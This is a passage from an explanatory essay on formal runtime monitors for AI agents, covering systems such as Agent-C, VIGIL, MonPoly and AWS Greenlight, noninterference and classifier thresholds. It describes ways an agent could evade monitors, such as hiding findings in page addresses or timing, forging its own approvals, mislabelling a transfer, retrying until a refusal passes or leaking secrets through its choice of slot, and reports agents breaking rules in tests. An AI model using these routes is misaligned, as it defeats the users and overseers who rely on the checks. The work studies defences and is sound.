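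Events also omit some details of the agent's actions. In the contract for website testing, an event includes the server and the type of request but not the rest of the page's address. The agent could write its findings into the address of a page on the client's site, and the event would look the same as an ordinary permitted request. Anyone who had taken over the site could then read the findings. David and colleagues exclude from their guarantee messages hidden in permitted content or in the timing of requests. A monitor could inspect the full address if events recorded it, but it would have to recognise findings in arbitrary text.

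### Clocks and approvals that the agent can write

A monitor's decisions depend on recorded facts, and the agent may be able to write some of them. The daily cap needs a trusted clock. In the model by David and colleagues, the monitor's environment, not the agent, timestamps each event.

Approvals are harder to protect because the agent usually takes part in obtaining them. Suppose the monitor enforces requirement 3 by looking for an email from the user that approves the transfer. The assistant can send email from the user's account, so it can write the approval itself. To prevent this, the monitor can ask the user through a phone app the assistant can't access, and store the answer where the assistant can't change it. The monitor should also write the question, using the amount and recipient in the pending call. If the assistant wrote the question, it could describe a transfer of 900 to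 a stranger as an electricity bill payment.

Outsiders can also influence the record. Checking an account number's *provenance*, meaning where it came from, can stop planted instructions from redirecting a payment. A simple check might accept any number that appears in something the assistant has already read, but an attacker could satisfy it by including the number in an email. In the MonPoly study, one planted line of text defeated a simple provenance check on 94 to 99 per cent of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the lookup that produced it stopped this attack without reducing detection or flagging more harmless runs. For the assistant, the equivalent rule is that an account number must come from a lookup in the user's address book, which the assistant must not be able to edit without approval.

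Enforcement also depends on who supplies the rules. *VIGIL* can compile rules from a skill's written documentation, but its threat model includes attackers who control the content of a skill. An attacker who also wrote the rules could permit the attack, so *VIGIL* assumes that the operator supplies them.

### Agent-C and the meaning of 100 per cent

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, a system that checks a tool call while the language model is still writing it. A developer writes rules about what must happen before or after other events, and Agent-C translates them into logic. An SMT solver then checks whether adding the call to the trace would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C has the model rewrite the offending part, which can be a single argument if the model is open-weight. Companies that sell access to closed models do not expose the probabilities needed for this, so Agent-C has those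 models generate a whole new call. It repeats the process until it gets a compliant call or reaches a limit on retries.

One rule requires the agent to identify a customer before it looks up an order, and the order must belong to that customer. The trace alone may not show who owns the order, so Agent-C can query the shop's records. DynaGuard, a different system, uses one language model to judge another's output against written policies. In one test, a customer asked to return a camera, and an agent guarded by DynaGuard looked up the order and disclosed its details without identifying the customer. Agent-C blocked the lookup until the agent had identified the customer.

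The tests used τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. For two closed models, the results were as follows:

| Model | Conformance alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility alone | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Open-weight models averaged 37.8 per cent conformance without a guard, 73.8 per cent with DynaGuard, 82.3 per cent with AgentSpec (a system of runtime rules for agents) and 100 per cent with Agent-C.

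An agent conforms if its trace satisfies the formal specification at every step. For unguarded agents, the conformance score measures how often they break the specification's rules. Agent-C refuses every call that would break them. Its perfect score, like that of the airline monitor by He and colleagues, therefore shows that the program works, but not that the specification expresses the policy correctly. The shop's refund rule, as printed, accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", whereas the shop's policy requires an existing gift card in the customer's account. Unless the refund tool checks this itself, a refund to somebody else's gift card would conform.

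Utility here means the share of tasks that an agent completes while complying with the policy, so an unguarded agent gets no credit for a task it completes by breaking a rule. Part of the improvement in utility may therefore come from tasks that both versions of the agent complete but only the guarded one completes without breaking a rule.

### VIGIL on labelled runs

*VIGIL* tested its monitor against labels that state whether each run contains a violation. This is harder than testing whether the monitor follows its own rules, because a badly translated rule can lower the score. On 152 runs, the monitor found 95.8 per cent of the violations, and 89.6 per cent of the runs it flagged contained one. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 15.8 points higher than that of the strongest alternative.

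The solver's answer is exact for the rules and events it receives. So if the labels were right, the remaining errors probably arose earlier, in translating the English rules or in turning tool calls into events.

VIGIL has to record which file an agent validated and when. In one recorded run of a driving task, the agent had to find moving objects in video from a car, and a rule required it to validate intermediate results before using them. It estimated the camera's motion, used the estimate without validating it, and then validated the final output. A monitor that recorded only that a validation had taken place could easily have accepted this run.

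The researchers then ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills from companies including NVIDIA and Databricks, and confirmed violations in 34. One was due to a defect in how NVIDIA's skills were specified to work together, and the maintainer acknowledged the defect.

### What recorded runs leave out

The MonPoly study tested how well formal rules work on the logs that security benchmarks already provide, replaying recorded runs without running any agents. Its five general rules covered deleting data, disabling protections, making payments, sending data to outsiders, and changing devices or settings. Each rule required approval before the risky action.

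The rules flagged the harmful final step in 71.8 per cent of the 483 attacks in STAC, a benchmark of harmful sequences built from ordinary-looking calls. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, they flagged 70.1 per cent of 1,931 successful attacks on agents built on GPT-4o. But they also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 22.0 to 37.8). The researchers consider this too high for automatic blocking, though it might be acceptable for choosing which runs a person should review.

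The main cause was that AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals. Every payment therefore counted as unapproved, and a rule meant to check what happened before a payment checked only whether the agent had made one. A list of keywords would have given the same results. The problem was worst in the banking tasks, where legitimate requests also involve payments. There the rules detected 97.4 per cent of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2 per cent of harmless runs. The logs also had no times, so nobody could use them to check the one-hour limit on approvals in requirement 3.

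Detection also has to come early enough to be useful. In 52.4 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7 per cent it fired only at that call. A live monitor could still refuse the call in the second group, but without earlier warning. In the remaining 29.9 per cent, no rule fired. These are recordings, so it is unknown what the agents would have done after a refusal.

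*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* proposes a twelve-field trace format to supply the missing information. Better logs would make rules about approvals and timing testable, but the logged values would also have to come from sources that neither the agent nor outsiders can write to.

### AWS Greenlight

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sells enforcement of this kind. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) describes a gateway that intercepts every tool call and applies rules written in Cedar, the company's open-source policy language. Users can write the rules in ordinary language, which the service converts into Cedar automatically.

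According to AWS's security blog, a language model drafts the converted rules, and a program confirms that they refer to real tools and parameters. A second program then translates each rule into a mathematical formula and looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. These checks will catch some conversion errors, but they would miss a daily cap of 10,000 where the user had asked for 1,000.

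AWS introduced a broader service, Greenlight, as a preview at its re:Invent 2026 conference. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, Greenlight denies access to all tools and network destinations until a team allows them. A language model drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Automated reasoning identifies conflicting rules and ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before approving a rule, the team can see which recorded calls it would block. Approved rules run in the AWS gateway or in an open-source sandbox called Strands Box, outside the software that runs the agent, so the agent can't change or bypass them.

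Denial by default helps achieve complete mediation, because a route that nobody thought of stays closed. This works only if all the agent's connections go through the gateway or sandbox. If the agent also has a bank password and an internet connection that bypasses the gateway, a rule in the gateway won't stop it from paying Ana.

The agent may also influence its rules indirectly. Greenlight can propose changes based on records of recent activity, so if an agent has often done something undesirable without anyone noticing, a draft might treat that behavior as normal. The team's approval is the safeguard against this, so the system's security depends partly on how well the team reviews proposed changes.

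ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports that AWS chief executive Matt Garman told the conference that Greenlight's proofs mean agents never break their specified rules. He argued that even an error rate of 0.1 per cent per step gives only about a 35 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. (If errors are independent, the figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.) But that calculation counts errors of every kind, while Greenlight can block only those that break a rule, so an agent could still book the wrong flight while following every rule.

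Shawn Bice, also of AWS, was more careful about the limits in an interview with the Czech trade magazine Computertrends (*AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*). He said that a proof covers only the policies and the system the customer has specified and modelled. Greenlight can show that the legal and finance departments have asked for incompatible rules, but people have to settle the conflict. He declined to give a general estimate of how long it takes to turn a company's policies into rules, and he called Greenlight one tool among several.

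Bice's own example shows why that estimate is difficult. He suggested that an airline could give its agent the rule never to leave a passenger stranded. No field in a booking call records whether a passenger is stranded, so the airline would first have to replace the rule with one a monitor can check, such as never cancelling a seat before confirming another. An agent could follow that rule and still strand the passenger by moving them to a flight the following week.

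## Rules that can only be checked by comparing runs

Under requirement 6, the meeting slots that the assistant offers must not depend on why other slots are taken. This rule is exact once someone has listed what counts as an offer and what counts as a reason, whereas a rule about stranded passengers needs interpretation. The calendar records which slots are busy and why, and each offer is a field in a tool call. But even with a complete record of each run, a monitor that watches one run at a time can't enforce the rule without also refusing harmless offers.

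### Two runs with the same free slots

Suppose a colleague asks the assistant for a time to meet. Pandey and colleagues give a pair of runs much like these:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | busy | busy |
| 10:00 and 11:00 | free | free |
| Hidden reason for 9:00 | ordinary meeting | confidential interview |
| Slot offered | 10:00 | 11:00 |

In both runs the assistant offers a free slot and doesn't mention the 9:00 appointment. An audit of run B alone would find nothing wrong, because an assistant could offer 11:00 for many harmless reasons. But the runs differ only in the hidden reason for the appointment, so unless the assistant chooses at random, that difference must have changed the offer. A colleague who knew this habit could infer the interview from an offer of 11:00.

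A monitor that follows copied data misses this flow because the offer contains no text from the calendar entry. The reason only affected which of two permitted slots was chosen. Security researchers call this an *implicit flow*.

### Hyperproperties and noninterference

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general definition of such rules. An ordinary property *P* is a set of acceptable runs, or traces, and a system has the property if every trace it can produce is in *P*. A *hyperproperty* *H* is a set of sets of traces, each of which is the complete set of traces that an acceptable system can produce. A system satisfies *H* if the set of all traces it can produce is a member of *H*.

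Any property can be rewritten as a hyperproperty, but many hyperproperties cannot be rewritten as properties. For example, requiring the mean response time to be under one second in each run is a property, but requiring it over all runs together is not, because whether a slow run is acceptable then depends on how fast the others are.

Requirement 6 also can't be expressed as an ordinary property, for the same reason. A system that can produce only run A satisfies it, and so does a system that can produce only run B. Any ordinary property that accepted both systems would have to allow both runs, so it would also accept a system that can produce either, and that system breaks the requirement.

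The classic example of a hyperproperty is *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, explains it with two groups of users. The first group does not interfere with the second if deleting the first group's commands from any sequence of commands never changes what the second group observes. Requirement 6 is weaker, because the private calendar may affect what colleagues see, but only through which slots are free. A permitted exception of this kind is called *declassification*.

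Clarkson and Schneider also extend safety properties to *k-safety* hyperproperties. For these, at most *k* finite traces are enough to show any violation, and nothing that happens later or in other runs can repair it. Ordinary safety properties are the case *k* = 1. Requirement 6 is a 2-safety hyperproperty, since two traces, such as A and B, are enough to prove a violation.

They prove that a system satisfies a *k*-safety hyperproperty exactly when *k* copies of it, running side by side, satisfy a related safety property. If the part of the assistant that picks slots were a short conventional program, a developer could therefore verify requirement 6 by induction. The developer would consider two copies that start with the same free slots and different reasons, and prove that their offers stay equal at every step. If a language model picks the slots, this proof faces the same obstacles as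 any other proof about the model.

### Why a monitor of single runs detects no violation

Pandey and colleagues state the purpose condition for a system with trace set *S* as follows:

∀ *t*, *t′* ∈ *S*. low(*t*) = low(*t′*) ∧ *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t′*)) ⇒ α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t′*))

Here low(*t*) is the declared purpose and any other non-sensitive input, and hi(*t*) is the sensitive context, in this case the full calendar. *D* extracts the part of that context that the purpose allows the agent to reveal, which is the list of free slots. obs(*t*) is the agent's outward disclosure, and α keeps the parts of it that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered, any reason attached and the recipient. So if two runs have the same non-sensitive inputs and the same free slots, the agent must disclose the same policy-relevant information in both.

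Their central argument has three premises:

1. The monitor's verdict depends on one trace. It may see everything in that trace, including the hidden reason, and may use any method to decide.
2. Every trace complies when taken alone. If *S* contains only *t*, the condition compares *t* with itself, and α(obs(*t*)) always equals itself.
3. The monitor never flags a trace that complies alone.

The monitor therefore can't flag any trace, so it detects no violations. A better language model inside the monitor wouldn't help.

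The proof depends mostly on what the third premise counts as a false alarm. Flagging run B can be a false alarm even if the assistant that produced it does leak, because an assistant that offers 11:00 whatever the 9:00 appointment is would produce exactly the same trace. A monitor that blocks run B would therefore also block an assistant that doesn't leak. To tell the two apart, the monitor would have to compare run B with what the same assistant would have offered if the 9:00 appointment had been an ordinary meeting.

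Requirement 6 can be violated only if two possible runs agree on the ordinary inputs and the free slots but differ in what they disclose. If the other rules already determine the offer, the reasons cannot affect it, so the theorem does not apply and a monitor of single runs is enough.

Choosing *D* and α can take considerable human judgment. The impossibility result holds for any choice, but a poor choice changes what counts as a leak. If α ignored the wording of messages, for example, an assistant could write "sorry, only 11:00" before an interview and "11:00 works" before an ordinary meeting, and the condition would treat the two messages as the same.

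### Agents that act at random

The condition is too strict for language models, which usually choose their output partly at random. If an assistant tosses a fair coin to choose between 10:00 and 11:00, its offer reveals nothing about the reason, yet two of its runs can easily differ. For such agents, Pandey and colleagues instead require the offer to be statistically independent of the reason, given the ordinary inputs and the free slots. This means that changing only the reason must not change the probability of any offer.

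Checking which offers are *possible* isn't enough either. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, but if the system picks among the three options with equal probability, its output matches the secret two-thirds of the time.

A single run still can't show whether the assistant leaks information, because the coin-tossing assistant and one that favours 11:00 before interviews could both offer 11:00. Comparing runs doesn't give certainty here either. For any finite number of runs, there is a safe agent and a leaky agent whose probabilities are too close to distinguish from that many runs.

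The number of runs needed to detect a leak grows quickly as the leak gets smaller. Suppose the assistant offers 11:00 half the time before an ordinary meeting and 60 per cent of the time before an interview. An auditor needs about 390 runs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the difference is one percentage point instead of ten, the auditor needs about 39,000 of each.

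### What judges and guardrails detect

Pandey and colleagues built a program that searches for the shortest sequences of individually permitted actions that break a policy. For requirement 6, it runs two copies of a small model of the assistant and uses a solver to find a pair of runs with the same free slots but different offers. They then gave this pair to nine LLM judges, language models that decide whether an action meets a requirement. The judges included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test used ten scenarios with three repetitions each, and the judges first saw one action at a time.

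Eight of the nine judges never blocked an action in the leaking pair. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in 3 of 30 trials, but also in 1 of 30 trials without a leak. All nine blocked an openly forbidden action, forwarding material to an outsider, in 30 of 30 trials, so they weren't approving everything. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

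The single-action result was almost guaranteed, because each action was permitted and a judge was right to approve it. The more useful finding is that most of the models recognised the dependence once they could compare runs. It is less clear how reliable they would be as auditors, because the study reports no matching test on pairs without a leak, and a judge that flagged every pair would also score 30 out of 30.

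The researchers reproduced the problem in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. A guard checked tool permissions, purpose labels, the origin of data and consent. It allowed all three actions in both runs, although the assistant offered different slots in each.

They also surveyed six guardrails and estimated, from the published designs and without running the software, which of eight kinds of violation each could detect. Asking a person to approve each tool call covered none, because the person sees only the current action. Task Shield, which compares actions with the user's task, covered one. RTBAS and CaMeL, which track how data moves through a run, covered three and five respectively. Fides and SAFEFLOW, which attach security labels to data, each covered seven. None of the six compares runs, so all miss dependence on a hidden reason. The scores are deliberately generous,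 and the actual software might do worse on the other seven kinds. Fides's developers acknowledge that it does not stop information from leaking through an agent's choice of what to do next.

### What agents did

Pandey and colleagues tested whether a real agent leaks in this way by running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 80 scheduling trials in which the free slots stayed the same and only the hidden reason changed. They found no leak, which gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 3.7 per cent on the leak rate per trial for these tasks. An early analysis had reported a strong signal because the analysis program counted a word that happened to differ between the two conditions, even though the slots offered were identical. That choice of α nearly produced a false discovery. The corrected result is only weak evidence about other tasks or later models, and the model's own behaviour prevented a leak in these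 trials, not a monitor.

In another experiment, an agent did break a rule, but of a different kind. The user had agreed to the disclosure of a limited total amount of calendar information, and each permitted disclosure counted toward the limit. An agent built on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose brought no measurable improvement, with 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented all violations and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. A second agent, built on Gemma-4, never broke the rule.

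This consent rule is an ordinary safety property, like the daily cap, so the experiment provides no evidence about how often agents break rules such as requirement 6.

### Stricter rules

A developer who accepts false blocks can replace requirement 6 with a stricter rule about single runs. The simplest such rule forbids the assistant from sending anything to a colleague once it has read the reason for any appointment. This has the same form as Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file, so a monitor can enforce it. But if the calendar tool always returns the reasons with the times, the assistant can never offer a slot.

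Security tools that track information flow can be more selective, but they still have to treat many harmless outputs as possible leaks. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (Algehed and Flanagan, 2020) describes the resulting number of false alarms on real-world programs as untenable.

A less drastic rule specifies exactly what the assistant must offer, such as the three earliest free slots in a standard message. The monitor computes the correct offer from the free slots and refuses anything else. Two runs with the same free slots therefore produce the same offer, so requirement 6 holds. The message has to be standard because the assistant could hint at the reason in free text. The drawback is that the assistant can't use discretion, for example to avoid a slot straight after a long meeting.

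### Comparing sampled runs

An auditor can copy the calendar, replace the interview with an ordinary meeting, and run the assistant on both versions in a sandbox that sends no real email. This leaves the assistant free to choose, but each comparison needs extra runs and covers only the reasons the auditor thought to try. If an agent's behavior varies randomly between runs, even hundreds of them may not expose a small dependence on the reason. By the time the auditor finds a leak, the assistant may already have sent many offers that leak the same information.

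A live monitor could make the same comparison before releasing each offer, but this would delay the offers. It could avoid the extra runs by searching the log for a past run with exactly the same free slots, but it would seldom find one. Reusing the earlier offer whenever it did would make the log look consistent, but that offer might itself have depended on the reason.

### Running a copy for each level of access

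*Secure multi-execution*, which Devriese and Piessens describe in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, prevents the leak rather than detecting it. It runs a program once for each level of secrecy. Each copy receives the inputs its level may see and default values for the rest, and only the outputs it sends to its own level take effect.

For the assistant, a public copy would receive the free slots without the reasons, and a private copy would receive the whole calendar. Colleagues get email only from the public copy, and the user gets reports only from the private one. Since the public copy never receives the reasons, its offers can't depend on them. The theorem about monitors doesn't apply, because this method changes what the program reads instead of judging a finished trace. Basic secure multi-execution would hide the whole calendar from the public copy, so the free slots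 need an exception. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Secure Multi-Execution*, developed a version that allows declassification.

For a small deterministic language, Devriese and Piessens prove that this method makes every program noninterferent. They also prove that if a program was already secure, and secrets didn't affect whether it finished, its inputs and outputs stay the same on any run that finishes normally. They measured the overhead in a JavaScript engine with two security levels. Running the copies in sequence at least roughly doubled most programs' running time but used little extra memory. Running them in parallel on two processor cores added 2 to 25 per cent to the time and 50 to 100 per cent to the memory. One program that spent much of its time waiting for input and output ran faster than normal because the two copies could wait at the same time.

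With more levels, the running time can become impractical. Algehed and Flanagan prove that if a method treats the program as a black box, guarantees noninterference and leaves secure programs unchanged, its running time grows exponentially with the number of parties whose information must be kept apart. Ten people can form 1,024 groups, and each group may need a separate level.

Devriese and Piessens expect the method to extend to programs that make random choices, but they do not prove it. It would still block the leak, because the public copy lacks the reasons whatever it chooses. However, the two copies could choose differently. The public copy might offer a colleague 10:00 while the private copy tells the user that it offered 11:00. To prevent this, the private copy would have to read what the public copy sent. If the two copies of a deterministic program try to send different things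 to the public, the original program probably leaked, but with a language model the difference may just be chance.

### Keeping the reasons from the assistant

If the assistant only has to offer slots, the private copy is unnecessary. The developer can give the assistant a calendar tool that returns only "free" or "busy" for each slot. Pandey and colleagues point out that generating each disclosure from the permitted view alone removes the dependence by construction. The assistant then receives identical input in runs A and B, so it has the same probability of offering 11:00 in both, without any assumption about the language model.

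This turns requirement 6 into an access rule: the agent that writes the offers must never read the reasons. The rule is a safety property of single runs. A monitor enforces it by refusing to return the reasons, without needing to examine the offers.

The rule has to cover every way the assistant could learn why the user is busy. The interview may also appear in the user's inbox, in a file or in the assistant's notes from an earlier task. An assistant that reads the user's email for other work would need a separate instance for scheduling, with its own memory. The free-or-busy view must also come from a fixed procedure. If a language model with access to the reasons for appointments decides whether a tentative one counts as busy, its decisions can reveal those reasons.

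An assistant that sees only "busy" can't give help that depends on the reasons for appointments, such as moving a routine lunch to make room for an urgent meeting. A user who wants this help has to relax the requirement, for example by marking each appointment as movable or fixed and letting the offers depend on the mark. Colleagues might then learn which appointments the user considers movable, but nothing more about them. Marking appointments by hand takes effort, and if the user asks a language model to do it from the full calendar, each mark can reveal up to one bit about the reason to the agent that makes the offers.

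## Rules that depend on meaning or judgment

An auditor can check the rule about meeting slots only by comparing runs. Requirement 4 forbids sending any email that contains personal data to an unapproved recipient. This rule applies to each email separately, but the auditor has no exact procedure for deciding whether an email contains personal data.

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, divides predicates along this line. A fixed procedure settles a *checkable predicate* from recorded facts without interpretation. The answer to a *judgment predicate* depends on interpretation, degree or value. Rhodes calls the first kind "decidable", by analogy with computability, but "checkable" avoids confusion with the halting problem. These two pairs follow Rhodes's examples:

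| Checkable | Judgment |
|---|---|
| The firm keeps its logs for 24 months | The disclosure is adequate |
| The disclosure went out within three business days | The conflict of interest is material |

To check the log rule, a program subtracts each log's creation date from its deletion date. To check the three-day rule, it needs two timestamps and a list of public holidays. Someone has to decide whose holidays count, and whether the period starts when the conflict arises or when the firm learns of it. After that, any two correct programs will give the same answer. No similar list of decisions would settle what counts as "adequate", which depends on the customer, the product and what else the customer already knows.

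The second pair comes from a single rule, that a firm must disclose material conflicts within three business days. Rhodes describes two ways of mishandling such a rule. A firm can leave "material" to code, which might pass any disclosure that mentions a conflict, and then certify compliance that nobody has assessed. Or it can pay for a language model to compare two dates, which code could do. The first mistake is more dangerous because nobody rechecks a rule that the code has passed.

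A rule that requires judgment can look checkable because it refers to a named field. One lending agent must not set `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. A program can read the field, but deciding whether the customer's words amounted to explicit consent takes interpretation. The agent also writes this field itself, so checking it confirms only what the agent recorded.

### Rules and standards

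Lawyers call this the distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit is a *rule*, with its content fixed before anyone drives. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a *standard*, because a court decides what counts as reasonable when it applies the phrase to what a driver did.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to create than standards but less to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires. The cost difference suggests that a rule is worth writing when many decisions will depend on it, which favours rules for a monitor that checks every action.

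A monitor also has to allow or refuse a disclosure before it goes out, whereas a court can decide afterward what "adequate" means. A monitor that applies a standard like this is therefore predicting how a court would later decide.

The alternative is to replace the standard with an exact proxy, but this loses part of what the standard covers. In accounting, for example, the standard is materiality. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99*, issued by the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1999, cites the Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. A common proxy treats a misstatement of less than 5 per cent of an item as immaterial. The SEC staff accept this as a first step, but they write that relying exclusively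 on any percentage has no basis in the accounting literature or the law.

The proxy goes wrong in both directions. It passes a 3 per cent error in revenue that turns a small loss into a small profit, which investors would probably care about, and fails a 6 per cent error in the stationery budget, which they probably wouldn't. Anyone who knows the threshold and wants to hide an error can also keep it to 4.9 per cent. An agent might get an error past the test without meaning to hide anything, by trying again after each refusal until something passes.

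More detail helps up to a point. The drafter could add an exception for errors that turn a loss into a profit. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how detailed a law is from when it gets its content, so objecting to a crude rule need not mean objecting to rules in general. But a drafter can add only the exceptions they foresee. Greater precision can also produce agreement without validity, as Rhodes says happened in psychiatry when diagnostic criteria became more specific.

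### Vague words and clear words

Whether a predicate is checkable has little to do with how hard it is to apply. Checking two years of logs on a thousand servers is tedious but needs no judgment. Rhodes points out that whether a judgment predicate applies can be obvious to anyone who reads the case.

Some judgment predicates are vague. Informed people disagree about whether a borderline disclosure is adequate, and there may be no fact that would settle it. Others are clear to people but hard for a program to evaluate. Almost any reader can tell that "the blue house opposite the station in Ely, top bell" gives away where someone lives, but a program that looks for street names and postcodes will miss it.

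If several people mark which of a thousand emails contain home addresses, they will agree on nearly all of them. A developer can measure a program's error rate against those labels, and better models should keep reducing it. For a rule that uses a word like "adequate", however, the measured error rate depends on who did the labelling. A better model can imitate one group of labellers more closely, but somebody still has to choose the group.

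The term "personal data" has clear cases and vague ones. "Ana was born on 3 May 1984" plainly contains personal data. "A colleague who has just come back from sick leave" might identify a specific person to a reader in the same office but not to a stranger.

### Requirement 4 as a formula

The logic of requirement 4 is simple:

∀ *x* : Email. *x*.recipient ∉ Approved → ¬Personal(*x*.body)

This is a safety property, and the monitor needs no memory to enforce it. If the monitor could always determine correctly whether Personal holds, it could enforce the requirement completely, by Ray's theorem about gates. Checking the first predicate only takes a lookup in a list, so all the uncertainty is in the second.

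The uncertain predicate also matters only when the recipient is not on the list, since the monitor can otherwise allow the email without examining the body. A developer could allow email to approved recipients only, a rule that can be enforced exactly but stops the assistant from answering anyone new. The monitor could compare the body with the phone numbers in the user's address book, but this catches only literal copies. Or it could track file labels as Tether does, but this would block many harmless emails and still miss personal details that arrived from an unlabelled source.

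To assess an email's body, the monitor needs a *classifier*, a program that estimates whether a text belongs to a category. An LLM judge can do this by giving each email a score from 0 (clearly compliant) to 1 (clearly violating). The monitor refuses the email if the score reaches a threshold. The guarantee then becomes statistical. The developer can claim at most something like "no more than 2 per cent of emails with personal data addressed to unapproved recipients get through", rather than that none do, and only for emails like those in the test.

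### The frontier between false blocks and misses

With *s* for the score and θ for the threshold, the two error rates are:

- miss rate β = P(*s* < θ | the email violates the rule)
- false-block rate α = P(*s* ≥ θ | the email complies)

Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. Suppose a judge gives only three scores, with these frequencies:

| Score | Among violating emails | Among compliant emails | Ratio |
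|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% | 14 |
| Medium | 25% | 15% | 1.7 |
| Low | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

A monitor that blocks only high-scoring emails misses 30 per cent of violations and blocks 5 per cent of compliant emails. If it also blocks medium-scoring emails, it misses 5 per cent of violations and blocks 20 per cent of compliant emails. To miss only 2 per cent of violations, it must also block a random 60 per cent of low-scoring emails, which raises the share of compliant emails blocked to 68 per cent.

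Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, to show that no rule based on these scores does better. For any permitted miss rate, the rule with the fewest false blocks refuses cases in order of the ratio in the last column, and refuses a random share of those with the last score it needs. Applying this rule at every miss rate gives the exact frontier between misses and false blocks.

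A *wrapper*, meaning extra software around the judge, can't get below this curve if it uses the same information. Any second rule it applies to the score amounts to a probability of refusal for each score. The wrapper can't distinguish a violating email from a compliant one if both score "low", so it must refuse both equally often. It can't catch the last 5 per cent of violations without also blocking the 80 per cent of compliant emails that share their score.

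How much this rules out depends on what "the same information" means. If it means one judge's score, a better model reading the same email may have a much better frontier. If it means the full text of the email, the frontier limits every possible model that reads only that text, but nobody knows where that frontier is.

Extra information cannot worsen the best achievable frontier, though a particular judge may not use it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same tool call and the same text, but the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in only 15 pairs and scored the two versions equally in the rest, and a half-billion-parameter judge never distinguished them. Where the log reliably records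 the source of an instruction, a monitor could check it directly, without a judge.

How much a second judge helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each misses 10 per cent of violations and the monitor blocks anything either one flags, the combined miss rate can be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent. It is 1 per cent if their errors are independent. The combined rate of false blocks can be as high as the sum of the two judges' individual rates.

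### Errors over many steps

Even if the monitor rarely errs on a single action, the chance of at least one error grows over a run. Suppose errors at different steps are independent, and the monitor wrongly blocks 5 per cent of compliant actions. The probability that it blocks nothing in a compliant run of 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If it also misses 2 per cent of violations, the probability that at least one of ten attempted violations gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent.

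Ray gives the general formula for the chance that at least one violation gets through. If each of *H* actions independently violates the rule with probability *q*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *q*β)^*H*. With a miss rate β of 2 per cent, a thousand actions that each have a 1 per cent chance of violating the rule carry about the same 18 per cent risk as the ten attempts.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the assistant resubmits the same email ten times and the judge always gives it the same score, the email gets through every time or never, so the risk stays at 2 per cent. However the attempts are related, if each has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds can't exceed 20 per cent. But an agent that rewrites the email after each refusal may raise the chance at each attempt. Depending on how false blocks cluster, the 50-step run could finish without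 one anywhere from 0 to 95 per cent of the time.

### What a conformal certificate promises

A developer who picks a threshold still has to know its miss rate. *Conformal calibration* sets the threshold from labelled examples, without assuming any particular distribution of scores. Suppose the developer has 39 emails that violate the rule and wants to miss at most 10 per cent of violations. The monitor scores all 39 and uses the fourth-lowest score as its threshold. If a new violating email comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the email only if its score is among the lowest four, which happens at most 10 per cent of the time.

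For a run of *H* steps, Ray divides the permitted risk δ by *H*. With *n* violating examples, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)δ/*H* rounded down. The chance that any violation gets through is then at most δ, because the probability of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the probabilities at each step, whether or not the errors are independent.

The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that swapping the calibration examples with the violations met in use would not change any probabilities. In practice, both have to come from the same source. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples as well as future emails, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that misses more violations than the guaranteed average. With 39 independent examples and no tied scores, about one threshold in thirty will miss more than a fifth of violations.

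The certificate does not limit false blocks, so a monitor that blocks every email satisfies it. The formula produces this monitor whenever *k* rounds down to zero. To avoid this while limiting the risk to 5 per cent over 50 steps, a developer needs at least 999 violating examples. Calibrating on whole runs instead removes the division by *H*, but the recorded runs must then be exchangeable with future ones.

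### How well judges separate the cases

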